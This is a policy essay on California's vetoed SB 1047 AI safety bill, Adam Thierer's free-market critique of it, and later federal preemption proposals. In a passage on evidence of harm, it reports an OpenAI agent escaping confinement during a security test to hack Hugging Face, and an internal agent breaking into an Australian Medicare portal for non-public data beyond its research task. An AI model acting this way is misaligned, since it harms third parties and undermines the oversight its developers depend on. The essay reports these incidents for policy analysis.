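# Adam Thierer's Free-Market Case for the Veto of California's SB 1047

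## What SB 1047 required, why Newsom vetoed it, and who Adam Thierer is

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a California bill that would have put safety duties on the companies building the largest AI models. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced it in February 2024. Both houses of the legislature passed it at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. According to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024), Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk gave it cautious support.

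Adam Thierer, an analyst at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, welcomed the veto in an article the next day and in another, written with Neil Chilson, on 9 October. Much of his case depends on SB 1047 being model-level regulation, meaning that its duties applied to building or releasing a model, regardless of how anyone later used it. Thierer prefers outcome-based regulation, which applies to what a system does in use and the harm it causes.

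### Which models the bill covered

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) placed duties on developers of "covered models". Under the enrolled text (the version both houses passed and sent to the governor), a model was covered only if its training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and that computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. The developer made its own reasonable estimate of this cost, which did not include salaries or data.

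A company could also become a developer by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new data. Fine-tuning a covered model produced a new covered model if it took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. The two pairs of numbers don't quite line up. At the price at which 10²⁶ operations cost exactly $100 million, 3 × 10²⁵ operations cost $30 million, so a firm could have spent $25 million on fine-tuning and stayed below the line. In that case its version would have counted as a "derivative" of the original model, and some of the original developer's duties extended to derivatives. (Read literally, the definition of a fine-tuned derivative also had a $10 million floor, which left out the cheap fine-tunes one would expect it to catch. This looks like a drafting slip.)

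Starting in 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency was to revise the operation counts every year. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* points out that the agency could not change the dollar amounts, which moved only with inflation. A model that cost $60 million to train would therefore have stayed outside the law, however capable it was, unless the legislature passed another bill.

### What counted as critical harm

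Nearly everything a developer had to do related to "critical harm", the bill's term for a short list of disasters that a covered model might cause or "materially enable":

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, with mass casualties as the result;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where the model carried out the attack or gave precise instructions for it;
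- the same scale of loss from a model acting with little human oversight, where a human who did the same thing would have committed a serious crime;
- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

The bill's definition of harm excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, and harm from a larger piece of software to which the model had not materially contributed. It also excluded discrimination, fraud, deepfakes and privacy violations unless they reached the scale of the listed disasters.

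### What developers had to do

Before training began, a developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, including by sophisticated state-level attackers. It had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant halting training and every copy of the model under its control, but not copies that other people had downloaded and were running themselves. The developer also had to write a safety and security protocol that set out its safeguards, its testing procedure and the conditions under which it would shut the model down, in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the company had followed it. It had to publish a redacted copy and give the state attorney general the full version on request.

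Before releasing a model, the developer also had to assess whether it could cause or enable a critical harm, keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not release the model. The developer made this judgement itself, although the attorney general could challenge it in court afterwards. No official had to approve a model in advance, so the bill did not create a licensing system.

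"Reasonable care" is the ordinary standard of negligence law. The bill listed factors for courts to weigh in applying it, such as the quality of a company's protocol, how faithfully the company had followed it, and how it compared with the protocols of developers of similarly powerful models. No factor was conclusive, so a company could follow its protocol fully and still lose in court if the protocol was poor.

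After a model's release, the bill required the developer to review its protocol each year and send the attorney general a statement of compliance signed by its chief technology officer or someone more senior. From 2026, the developer would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year and publish a redacted version of the audit. It would have had to report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours, including the theft of a model's weights (the numerical parameters that make it work) or a model acting without a user's request.

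The whistleblower provisions barred developers from silencing or punishing employees who told the state about violations or unreasonable risks of critical harm. The bill counted contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on these risks as employees. Developers also had to run an anonymous internal complaint channel and send monthly updates to anyone who used it.

SB 1047 also required operators of very large computing clusters to collect the identity, means of payment and business purpose of any customer who rented enough computing to train a covered model. The smallest cluster within the definition had a theoretical maximum speed of 10²⁰ operations a second. At that speed, it would take about eleven and a half days to perform 10²⁶ operations.

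### Penalties, and two companies compared

The heaviest fines applied only to violations that caused death, bodily injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. These fines could reach 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation, and 30% for any later one. For other violations, the attorney general could still ask a court for damages, legal fees and an order to comply.

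A developer that spent $150 million on computing for a training run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations would exceed both thresholds. It would need the protocol, security measures and shutdown capability in place before training began, and the risk assessment and safeguards before release. Its first compliance statement would be due within 30 days of release, and the audits and reviews would take place every year. If it broke the law and someone was hurt, the maximum civil penalty would be $15 million for the first violation and $45 million for each later one, plus any damages.

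A start-up that spends $5 million on a training run is at a twentieth of the dollar threshold and has none of these duties. The same is true if it spends the $5 million fine-tuning a larger company's covered model, which is half of the fine-tuning threshold. In *Guide to SB 1047*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) called this the one thing to know about the bill, with a "tiny exception" for some whistleblower protections. In the enrolled text, those protections bound developers of covered models and their contractors and subcontractors, so they would have applied to the start-up only if it did work for a developer of covered models.

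### The August amendments and the votes

The bill was stricter earlier in the summer. The amended version in LegiScan's *Bill Text* included a new Frontier Model Division, a state office that would have reviewed developers' annual certifications, published summaries of its findings and written the regulations. The August amendments removed the Division and gave the rule-writing to the existing Government Operations Agency. They also dropped the threat of perjury charges over developers' certifications to the state and replaced the requirement for "reasonable assurance" of safety with the more familiar standard of reasonable care.

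The final bill kept the Board of Frontier Models, a nine-member body that would have had to approve the agency's regulations before they took effect. The governor would have appointed five members, including one from the AI industry and one from the open-source community, so the bill Newsom vetoed would have let him choose a majority of the board.

The Senate first passed the bill in May by 32 to 1, according to *SB 1047* (2024), a June hearing analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Sources differ on the Assembly vote of 28 August. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047 that aims to prevent AI disasters* reports 41 to 9, which was probably an early tally. An encyclopedia entry, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, gives 48 to 16, and the bill tracker FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier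 Artificial Intelligence Models Act* also counts 48 votes in favour and names the members. The encyclopedia entry gives 30 to 9 for the Senate's final vote on 29 August. Overriding a veto in California takes two-thirds of each house, or 27 senators and 54 Assembly members, so the Senate vote was large enough for an override but the Assembly vote was six short.

### Newsom's reasons

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to how the bill determined which models to regulate. He framed the debate as whether regulation should depend on the cost and computation behind a model or on "the system's actual risks regardless of these factors". He argued that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models "may emerge as equally or even more dangerous".

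The complaint described the bill accurately, since the agency could never have applied it below the dollar threshold. But it is an odd reason for having no law at all, because taken by itself it supports covering more developers.

Newsom also thought the bill covered too much. His veto message objected that it ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, helped to make critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and that it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" as long as a large system performed them. This part of the message is closest to Thierer's preference for outcome-based regulation. The objection is right about what triggered the bill's duties, since a company would have needed a protocol and an audit even if customers used its model only to draft emails. But it is less fair about the purpose of those duties, because the safeguards had to address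 only critical harms.

Finally, Newsom wanted regulation to be based on evidence and to keep pace with the technology. He would not accept a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He pointed to the federal AI Safety Institute, then developing guidance on national security risks, and to risk analyses by his own agencies under a September 2023 executive order. But the bill already required developers to consider the institute's guidance, and the state's own guidance had to be consistent with it. The yearly revision of the computing thresholds was also an attempt, though a limited one, to keep pace with the technology.

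Newsom vetoed the bill but still supported regulating AI. In his veto message, he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he wrote that safety protocols "must be adopted". He disagreed with "those who say there's no problem here to solve" and thought a California-only approach "may well be warranted". He also cited more than a dozen bills on specific AI risks that he had signed in the previous 30 days; California Compute's *sb 1047 veto* puts the number at 17. According to the same page, he set up an advisory panel to prepare a scientific analysis of AI risk for the legislature, whose members included the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and the Berkeley dean Jennifer Tour Chayes.

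### Adam Thierer and permissionless innovation

Thierer has spent his career at free-market institutes. He joined R Street in 2022 after more than a decade as a research fellow at the Mercatus Center at George Mason University. Earlier, he was president of the Progress & Freedom Foundation, a technology policy group that has since closed, and worked at the Cato Institute and the Heritage Foundation. In those years he wrote mostly about telecommunications, the internet, free speech and privacy, and he applied a position he had already worked out for other technologies to AI.

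He calls that position "permissionless innovation", also the title of his 2014 book. He argues that people should be free by default to try new technologies and business models, and that anyone who wants to restrict them must show that serious harm will follow. In his view, existing remedies such as product liability, consumer protection law and the courts can deal with most problems after they appear. He contrasts this with the precautionary principle, which requires innovators to show that a product is safe before selling it. His favourite precedent is the American internet of the 1990s, which grew under light federal rules.

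Thierer accepts an exception to the principle, which is that precaution can be justified where a harm is highly probable, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic. The critical harms SB 1047 targeted would be catastrophic, and some would be irreversible. It remains open to dispute how likely they are, how soon they might come, and whether imposing duties on model developers is a good way to prevent them. Before the veto, Thierer had joined coalition letters opposing the bill.

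He also objected to a single state making such rules, drawing on federal preemption. Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it, and Congress can also bar the states from regulating a subject at all. SB 1047 included a clause that it would not apply "to the extent that it is preempted by federal law". By September 2024 Congress had not passed a general law on the safety of AI models, and Newsom cited the lack of federal action as a reason California might have to act alone.

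## Thierer's argument against the bill, tested premise by premise

The R Street Institute published Thierer's first response to the veto, "California Rejects AI Regulatory Extremism", on 30 September 2024. It is a short opinion piece and he doesn't set it out as a formal argument, but it goes into that form without much strain:

1. Regulation should deal with what a technology does in the world and leave its underlying capabilities alone.
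2. SB 1047 regulated capabilities. It used an arbitrary threshold, responded to hypothetical harms and created a new bureaucracy.
3. Existing agencies and the courts can already handle real harms.
4. The bill reached companies outside California, and other states might have copied it.
5. Slowing down American developers helps China.

Thierer concluded that Newsom had acted wisely and that other states should avoid model-level regulation. Nine days later, he and Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, published the R Street Institute's *A Sensible Approach to State AI Policy*. It is slightly more favorable to the final bill and offers states an alternative.

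### Outcomes and capabilities

Thierer considers a focus on outcomes rather than capabilities the most important principle in AI regulation. He quotes Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who chaired the House task force on AI, on the danger of "focusing on mechanisms instead of on outcomes". The principle is sensible because a large model has thousands of uses, nearly all harmless, and a rule on the model adds to the cost of every one. A rule on a single use, such as screening job applicants, doesn't affect the others, and the regulator can examine the results of that use so far.

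His examples of good practice are the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal regulator of car safety, which already oversee algorithmic systems in their own fields. But the first two don't wait for outcomes. A company can't sell a new drug in the United States until the FDA approves it, and the FAA certifies an aircraft design before any airline flies it. Both are much stricter than SB 1047, which required no such approval. The car regulator fits his principle better, since carmakers certify their own vehicles and the agency can order recalls. Each of the three agencies oversees one kind of product. Thierer comes close to saying so when he calls their authority "issue-specific by nature", and his principle is probably better stated that way: AI should be regulated sector by sector, before or after the fact as each sector needs.

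Sector rules are hard to apply to the harms SB 1047 lists. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a pathogen isn't working in a regulated industry. The criminal law can punish that person, but the developer is the one who can train the model to refuse, or check before release how much help it gives. An employer's use of a biased hiring tool is a natural place to regulate, but it is hard to see which use an agency would supervise when the harm is help with weapons.

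### What the bill required before training

Thierer wrote that SB 1047 proposed a "new general-purpose regulatory bureaucracy". That description fits the spring version of the bill much better than the one Newsom vetoed. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis of the March text, described a state entity that would oversee the development of powerful models. The August amendments removed the Frontier Model Division and left the Board of Frontier Models and the Government Operations Agency. Under the California Legislature's final text, the agency would update the computing thresholds, set rules for audits, and issue guidance on preventing critical harm each year. Neither body would have had authority over AI in general or the power to stop a company from training or releasing a model.

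Newsom described the board much as Thierer did, calling it in his veto message a state entity "to oversee the development of these models", which is very close to the committee's account of the March bill. The worry that the bureaucracy would grow also has some merit, because the yearly guidance could include more specific requirements under the developers' duties, and the agency might have added a good deal of detail over time.

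The second article is more careful. Thierer and Chilson grant that the amendments improved the bill "relative to its authoritarian origins" and reduced the risk of "onerous pre-approval processes". They still say it required "a range of reports and submissions before companies could even start training". The final text required one submission before training, a redacted copy of the safety protocol for the attorney general. The developer could start training without waiting for a reply, and the compliance statements came only after release.

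The preparation was more demanding than the paperwork, since the developer needed security, a shutdown capability and a testing plan in place before training the model. A critic could fairly call that a lot to ask, but it wasn't a pre-approval process.

### Whether the harms were hypothetical

Thierer's word "hypothetical" was accurate in September 2024 in that no AI model had caused any of the disasters on the bill's list. But the word can also mean that a harm is too unlikely to plan for, and Thierer shifts to that meaning without saying how likely he thinks the harms are. In *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*, published by Carnegie California, part of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Kohler and Klaus (2024) asked opponents of regulation to state the severity, likelihood and imminence of the harms they expected. They asked supporters to say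 how much they would be willing to burden development. They also quoted a warning from Anthropic that serious misuse might be possible in "perhaps as little as 1-3 years", which gives readers a time frame to check.

Some of the later evidence comes from the panel that Newsom set up after the veto. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) wrote that in just the three months since their draft, evidence had grown on two risks, models helping novices with weapons of mass destruction and humans losing control of AI systems. A press release from Wiener's office in the California State Senate quotes the passage. Thierer could accept this finding and still call the harms hypothetical, because evidence of a risk doesn't show that the harm has happened.

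However, there is now a documented case of an AI agent breaking into someone else's computers. In July 2026, *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* (Cameron, 2026) reported that an OpenAI agent had escaped confinement during a security test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

A breach in Australia had happened a month earlier but came to light later. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws partly on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, reports that on 19 June an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending without the usual safeguards of a public model. It failed to get non-public data from one government institute, then hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had documented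 the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of agent runs. OpenAI emailed the Australian agency responsible on 10 September. The agency noticed the email the next day, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after OpenAI sent it. According to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the company had taken too long to reveal the incident. OpenAI apologised.

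The incident was far too small to count as critical harm, since OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patient records or deleted data. The clause on cyberattacks would not have applied anyway, because it covered only attacks on infrastructure whose loss would have a debilitating effect in California. The clause on models that act with little human oversight fits the conduct better, because hacking a government server for data would plausibly be a serious crime if a human did it. But that clause also required mass casualties or $500 million of damage.

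The bill's rule on reporting incidents fits the case better. Reportable incidents included a covered model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" if this demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm. The agent's task was research, and nobody has reported that its instructions included hacking. If the model was large enough to be covered and the break-in counts as raising the risk, OpenAI would have had 72 hours to inform California's attorney general. The bill would not have required OpenAI to inform Australia, which it took at least 29 days to do.

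OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) places the incident in the company's internal training and evaluation. Rules about uses are hard to apply to it because no customer was using the agent. SB 1047 also fits the incident somewhat poorly, because its pre-release risk assessment did not apply to a model that a developer used only for training and evaluation. The relevant duties would therefore have been the ones that began before training, which Thierer and Chilson particularly disliked.

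### Existing agencies and tort law

Thierer counts 439 federal departments, plus dozens of independent agencies, that already have ways to deal with algorithms in their own areas. The United States has 15 cabinet departments, so the figure must include many bureaus and offices within them. The count also doesn't show whether any agency could make a developer test a general-purpose model for dangerous capabilities before releasing it, which is the power that matters for SB 1047. Kohler and Klaus note that many companies had promised such tests but no law required them. The federal body closest to the task was the AI Safety Institute, which worked with developers by agreement, and Thierer himself objects that Congress had never authorised it. His argument is stronger for everyday harms, where he can cite the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, on how much power over AI the government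 already has.

Thierer also relies on tort law, which lets injured people sue for damages. Kohler and Klaus argue that the common law already requires AI developers to take reasonable care that their products don't harm others, so the amended bill mostly spelled out the steps for meeting an existing duty. If they are right, it is hard for Thierer to rely on tort law and also call a bill built on reasonable care, its central standard, "radical".

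The best free-market answer is that the bill added much more than a standard. Kohler and Klaus concede that it would have widened the state's authority by allowing California to take a company to court for refusing to test. An ordinary negligence suit for damages requires an injured person, and the court decides what a reasonable company would have done once the facts are known. SB 1047 would have required protocols, audits and signed statements even from companies that had harmed nobody. It offered them no safe harbour in return, since a company that followed its protocol could still lose in court. Critics also feared that audits would turn a young field's early guesses into legal requirements. On this view, the bill mostly added burdens, because existing law already covered the useful part.

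That is a good answer, though the fear about early guesses seems overdone. Under the bill, courts would have had to consider how a developer's protocol compared with those of similar developers, so the standard would have changed with industry practice. Kohler and Klaus think independent audits could help flexible standards develop. They recommend keeping what they call the bill's "trust but verify" approach, in which companies choose their own methods but must meet a minimum standard of openness and diligence. Otherwise, they say, companies would be left to make private guesses about what a court will decide after a disaster.

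Both sides may also overstate how settled the law is. If a terrorist builds a weapon with a model's help, the developer will argue that the terrorist's crime caused the deaths. This defence sometimes works, depending largely on whether the crime was foreseeable. Insofar as the developer's duty was uncertain, the bill did more than clarify it, and tort law offers less protection than Thierer supposes.

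Even a clear duty works badly when the developer can't pay for the harm. Suppose a company worth $2 billion has a model with a 2-in-1,000 chance of causing $50 billion of damage, and a safeguard costing $20 million would halve that chance. The safeguard prevents $50 million of expected damage (one-thousandth of $50 billion), so a reasonable company would buy it. But the company can lose at most the $2 billion it has, so its expected liability is $4 million without the safeguard (0.002 × $2 billion) and $2 million with it. Skipping the safeguard saves the company $20 million and adds only $2 million of expected liability, which leaves it $18 million ahead. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. It gets worse as the possible harm grows, so a rule that applies only after the harm works worst for mass-casualty events.

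A defender of Thierer could reply that the largest developers are worth far more than $2 billion, and that compulsory insurance would cover the others. Insurers would then have reason to inspect a model before anything went wrong. Compulsory insurance seems the most promising free-market remedy, although neither article proposes it, and it is itself a rule that applies before any harm. SB 1047 only partly addressed the problem. Its maximum fines were small compared with a $50 billion loss, but courts could disregard a corporate structure set up to avoid liability, and the attorney general could seek an injunction before anyone was hurt.

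### California's reach, and competition with China

Thierer is right that the bill had extraterritorial reach. It defined a developer as any person who trained a covered model, whether or not that person was based in California. This alone would probably not have made it unconstitutional. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California rule on the sale of pork from out-of-state farms and declined to strike down a state law merely because it had large effects in other states.

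It is less clear how much the bill's reach beyond California matters in practice. Newsom wrote in his veto message that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, so a large share of the likely targets were already in the state. Thierer's stronger worry is that many states will pass similar but conflicting laws. He and Chilson count 762 pending AI measures in 45 states, but that total includes AI bills of every kind, so it is weak evidence of how many states were about to regulate frontier models.

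The China premise has the least support. Thierer says that SB 1047's approach would have "crippled America's broader AI capabilities" but gives no estimate of its cost. The duties would have applied to companies that spent more than $100 million on computing for a single model. In Kohler and Klaus's account, supporters said that most developers had already made similar promises voluntarily, at the White House in 2023 and in Seoul in 2024. The bill would also have made American models harder for China to steal, by requiring defences against state-backed hackers.

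A better version of the premise concerns open models, which anyone can download and modify. If fear of liability had made American companies stop releasing them, developers around the world might have built on Chinese models instead. Supporters said the amendments had largely dealt with this problem, but a developer would still have had to take reasonable care over some modified versions of its model, and it is hard to know how a cautious legal department would have reacted.

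### How Newsom's reasons differ from Thierer's

Thierer quotes the veto message four times to support his argument. In the first quotation, Newsom worries about "the potential expense of curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement". Thierer leaves out the first half of that sentence, where Newsom warns about smaller, specialised models. He also quotes Newsom as stressing that AI policy must be "led by experts". In the message, that phrase describes work already under way at federal and state agencies, and Newsom credits that work with leading to the AI bills he had just signed. This changes the sense only slightly, since Newsom says elsewhere that regulation must rest on evidence, but in the original passage he is defending state regulation.

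The two men both wanted rules to take account of how people use a system, and both thought the bill's threshold measured the wrong thing. Thierer called it arbitrary. It did have a precedent. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, traces the computing thresholds in American bills to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. But 10²⁶ is a round number, and computing power is only a rough guide to danger.

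They drew opposite lessons from this. Thierer saw a bad threshold as a reason to give up regulating models. Newsom's complaint about small models points towards covering more of them, perhaps as the European Union does. According to CSIS, the EU's thresholds are lower and its regulators can also designate smaller models that pose a systemic risk. Thierer would surely have liked that approach less than SB 1047. Newsom also called for "proactive guardrails" and severe consequences for bad actors, while Thierer closed by recommending "humility and forbearance".

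### The ALEC model act

Thierer and Chilson's alternative comes from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a mostly conservative group that drafts bills for state legislators to copy. ALEC's *Model State Artificial Intelligence Act* would set up an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy under a state's attorney general. The office would review the state's existing rules on AI for barriers to remove and for gaps where the law fails to prevent harm. Thierer and Chilson say the act also requires an inventory of the state's own uses of AI, but the act provides only that each agency "may" compile it.

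The office would also run a "learning laboratory", in which companies try out AI products and the state studies the results. A company in the programme could apply for a regulatory mitigation agreement, which might reduce its fines or give it time to fix a violation before any penalty. It would first have to show that it had the expertise and money to run the test responsibly, and a plan for limiting the risks. The agreement would last up to 12 months and could be extended once for the same length. Participants would have to report any consumer harm or privacy breach immediately, rather than within SB 1047's 72 hours, but joining would be voluntary.

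Utah already had a similar office and laboratory, and its legislature revised both in a 2026 bill. ALEC still promotes the model act in its *State AI Policy Toolkit*, where it describes the office as advisory.

The act looks quite reasonable as a way for a state to learn about chatbots in clinics or software in insurance, but it is a poor substitute for SB 1047 because it places no duties on a frontier developer that stays out of the laboratory. It also defines a gap in the law as a failure to deal with "substantial, non-speculative, concrete, and redressable harm" from a specific use of AI. An office that shared Thierer's view of the critical harms would call them speculative and leave them out of its review. Unless the legislature renewed it, the whole act would expire after a year, so even a mitigation agreement signed on the office's first day could not last beyond its initial 12 months.

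## His case for federal preemption, from 2024 to 2026

In his article of 30 September 2024, Thierer predicts that the debate will move to Washington, but he doesn't ask Congress to override the states. In the October article, he and Chilson want a national policy but doubt that Congress will act soon. His explicit case for federal preemption appears in other writing and predates SB 1047.

In January 2024, a month before Wiener introduced the bill, Thierer wrote on a technology policy blog, the Technology Liberation Front (2024), that America needed "some sort of preemption of most of the state and local constraints" on AI. He wanted a federal framework like the one the internet had in the 1990s, but he didn't expect to get it. No AI bill then in Congress would have displaced much state regulation, and he thought anything Congress passed would probably add federal mandates to the state ones.

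### The learning period moratorium

In May 2024 the R Street Institute published Thierer's proposal for a "learning period" moratorium of unspecified length. Congress would block any new general-purpose AI regulator, new licensing schemes, open-ended liability for algorithms, and state or local rules that interfered with a national market. The moratorium would have limited new federal mandates as well as state ones.

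Under Thierer's proposal, existing law on civil rights, consumer protection and national security would still apply, and governments could fill gaps or require transparency. States would keep authority over some of their traditional fields, including education, insurance and law enforcement. Thierer admitted that the boundary between federal and state authority would be hard to draw, because AI touches almost every field. If a national framework proved impossible, he wanted states to agree on light rules, perhaps through interstate compacts.

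The moratorium was meant to give policymakers time to find out which problems needed regulation. But Thierer didn't say what evidence would answer that question for frontier models, or who would collect it. SB 1047's incident reports and audits would have produced some of that evidence. His exception for transparency measures could cover such reports, so a moratorium on his terms needn't have blocked everything in the bill.

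He offered three precedents, and none of them quite fits. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 stopped states from prohibiting anyone from offering telecommunications services, but it left a powerful federal regulator in place and let states protect public safety and consumers with rules that treated competitors equally. The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 began as a three-year pause and became permanent in 2016, but it was about taxes. The Commercial Space Launch Amendments Act of 2004 is the closest match. It held back federal rules meant to protect people who choose to fly on private spacecraft, but launch companies still needed a federal licence, which was meant to protect people on the ground. The victims of a critical harm would be more like the people on the ground, since they never agreed to the risk.

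### The ten-year moratorium of 2025

Congress took up a version of the idea a year later. On 22 May 2025 the House passed a large budget bill, H.R. 1, with a provision that would have barred states and cities for ten years from enforcing laws aimed at AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. Thierer and Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas law school, explained and largely defended the provision in *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* (Frazier and Thierer, 2025).

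The provision left Congress and federal agencies free to write new AI rules, but Thierer's own proposal would have limited them. The provision restricted states more than his proposal would have, with exceptions only for certain kinds of law and none for fields such as insurance or education. States could enforce laws that made AI easier to deploy or that treated it the same as other systems doing a comparable job.

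Frazier and Thierer advised states to write technology-neutral laws, which could be tricky. They suggested, for example, that a state worried about AI discrimination in lending could strengthen its law for all automated decision-making systems. But automated decision systems were one of the three things the moratorium named, so it might well have applied to the new law. A law that also covered human loan officers would have been less likely to conflict with the moratorium. It is hard to think of a technology-neutral law for the harms in SB 1047, because no ordinary product needs a test of how much it helps a novice make a pathogen.

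Republicans put the moratorium in a budget bill because such bills need only a simple majority in the Senate. But the Byrd rule bars provisions with no real effect on the budget from these bills. Supporters pointed to $500 million of spending on AI modernisation in the same part of the bill. By the end of June, Republican senators Marsha Blackburn and Ted Cruz had agreed on a compromise that cut the moratorium from ten years to five. Thierer recommended the compromise as a path forward. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026). The margin probably overstates the opposition, since few senators want to be recorded supporting a provision that is about to lose.

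### What Thierer told Congress in September 2025

Thierer returned to the subject on 18 September 2025, before a House Judiciary subcommittee. In *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"* (2025), he said Congress could either try another moratorium or preempt particular kinds of state law. His account of the second option is the most detailed version of his case.

Congress would expressly preempt state rules on frontier labs and models. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the renamed AI Safety Institute, would "oversee frontier model safety and security issues", and Congress could give them more authority and money to do so. Congress would also preempt state requirements for audits or impact assessments of algorithmic bias, so that only the federal government could impose such duties in advance.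 A standing working group under NIST and CAISI would handle the remaining issues, for example by agreeing on common definitions for child-safety rules.

States would still enforce their general laws against harmful uses of AI. They would also keep control of AI in policing, schools and elections, and could run learning laboratories like the one in the ALEC model act.

This plan is hard to reconcile with the principle that government should regulate outcomes and leave capabilities alone. Thierer proposes making the federal government mostly responsible for development and the states for use. In 2024 he had used the same distinction to argue that government should leave development alone. Overseeing a model's safety requires examining what it can do, whether the regulator is state or federal.

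The conflict is smaller if "oversee" means voluntary testing and technical standards, since NIST mostly does that work and has no general power to regulate companies. Thierer had also complained in 2024 that Congress never authorised the AI Safety Institute, and here he asks Congress to authorise it. But he then allows "light-touch" federal safety rules, possibly including transparency requirements and tailored liability. If those rules applied to frontier developers, they would be mild model-level regulation.

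His reasons are mostly about which government should act. He argues that state officials lack the technical expertise and classified intelligence that federal officials have, and that state rules affect people in other states. He adds that AI products become more useful as they gain users, and that differing state rules get in the way of a single market. The point about expertise is persuasive, and people who want more regulation also make it. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026) argues that only the federal government can handle the hardest security questions, and that it should start building the capacity now. Bullock works at the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a research group concerned with the risks of advanced AI. But neither expertise nor classified information is a reason to stop the states before a federal system exists.

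### From the executive order to the FRONTIER Act

Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republican lawmakers were circulating new preemption language two months after the testimony. That attempt failed too. In December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also asked for a legislative proposal, since an executive order can't repeal a state statute.

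The politics changed in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. Until then, by Bullock's account, the administration had dismissed concerns about AI's national security risks and worked mainly on preempting state safety laws. On 4 June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Thierer had quoted Obernolte in 2024 to argue against regulating mechanisms.

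According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft would have preempted for three years state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not laws on their use and deployment. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. In exchange, large developers would have had to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents to CAISI and hire licensed auditors.

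In outline, the draft is close to what Thierer had asked for nine months earlier, with CAISI overseeing the models and the states policing uses, but its details look more like SB 1047. It identified frontier models by the computing power used to train them, with the same threshold as the California bill, 10²⁶ operations. Obernolte kept that threshold when he introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. His office's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) presents the act as part of the same framework.

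| | SB 1047 as passed | June 2026 draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
| Money test | Training cost above $100 million | Revenue above $50 million; most duties above $500 million | Most duties above $50 million in revenue and from $1 billion in AI spending, over three years |
| Scale of harm | Mass casualties or $500 million | More than 50 people or $1 billion | More than 50 people or $1 billion |
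| Outside review | Yearly audit | Licensed auditor every six months | Yearly audit; continuing review by a licensed body for the very largest developers |
| Effect on state law | None | Three-year bar on rules for model development | Bar on three subjects, with no end date in that section |

The federal bill is much stricter than SB 1047 on one important point, the power to halt a model. Under SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, no official could do this without going to court. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a renewable final order would last 90. Violating either could cost $10 million a day. This is a lot of power over a company's product, though it is not the pre-approval that Thierer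 had feared in California.

A free-market reader might still like the clause that makes these orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a model on such grounds. In June the administration had used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public. Bullock calls this an improvised, de facto licensing regime without due process. Thierer's comparison of a clear federal policy with a messy set of state rules leaves out the possibility that Congress passes nothing and the executive branch makes up the rules as it goes.

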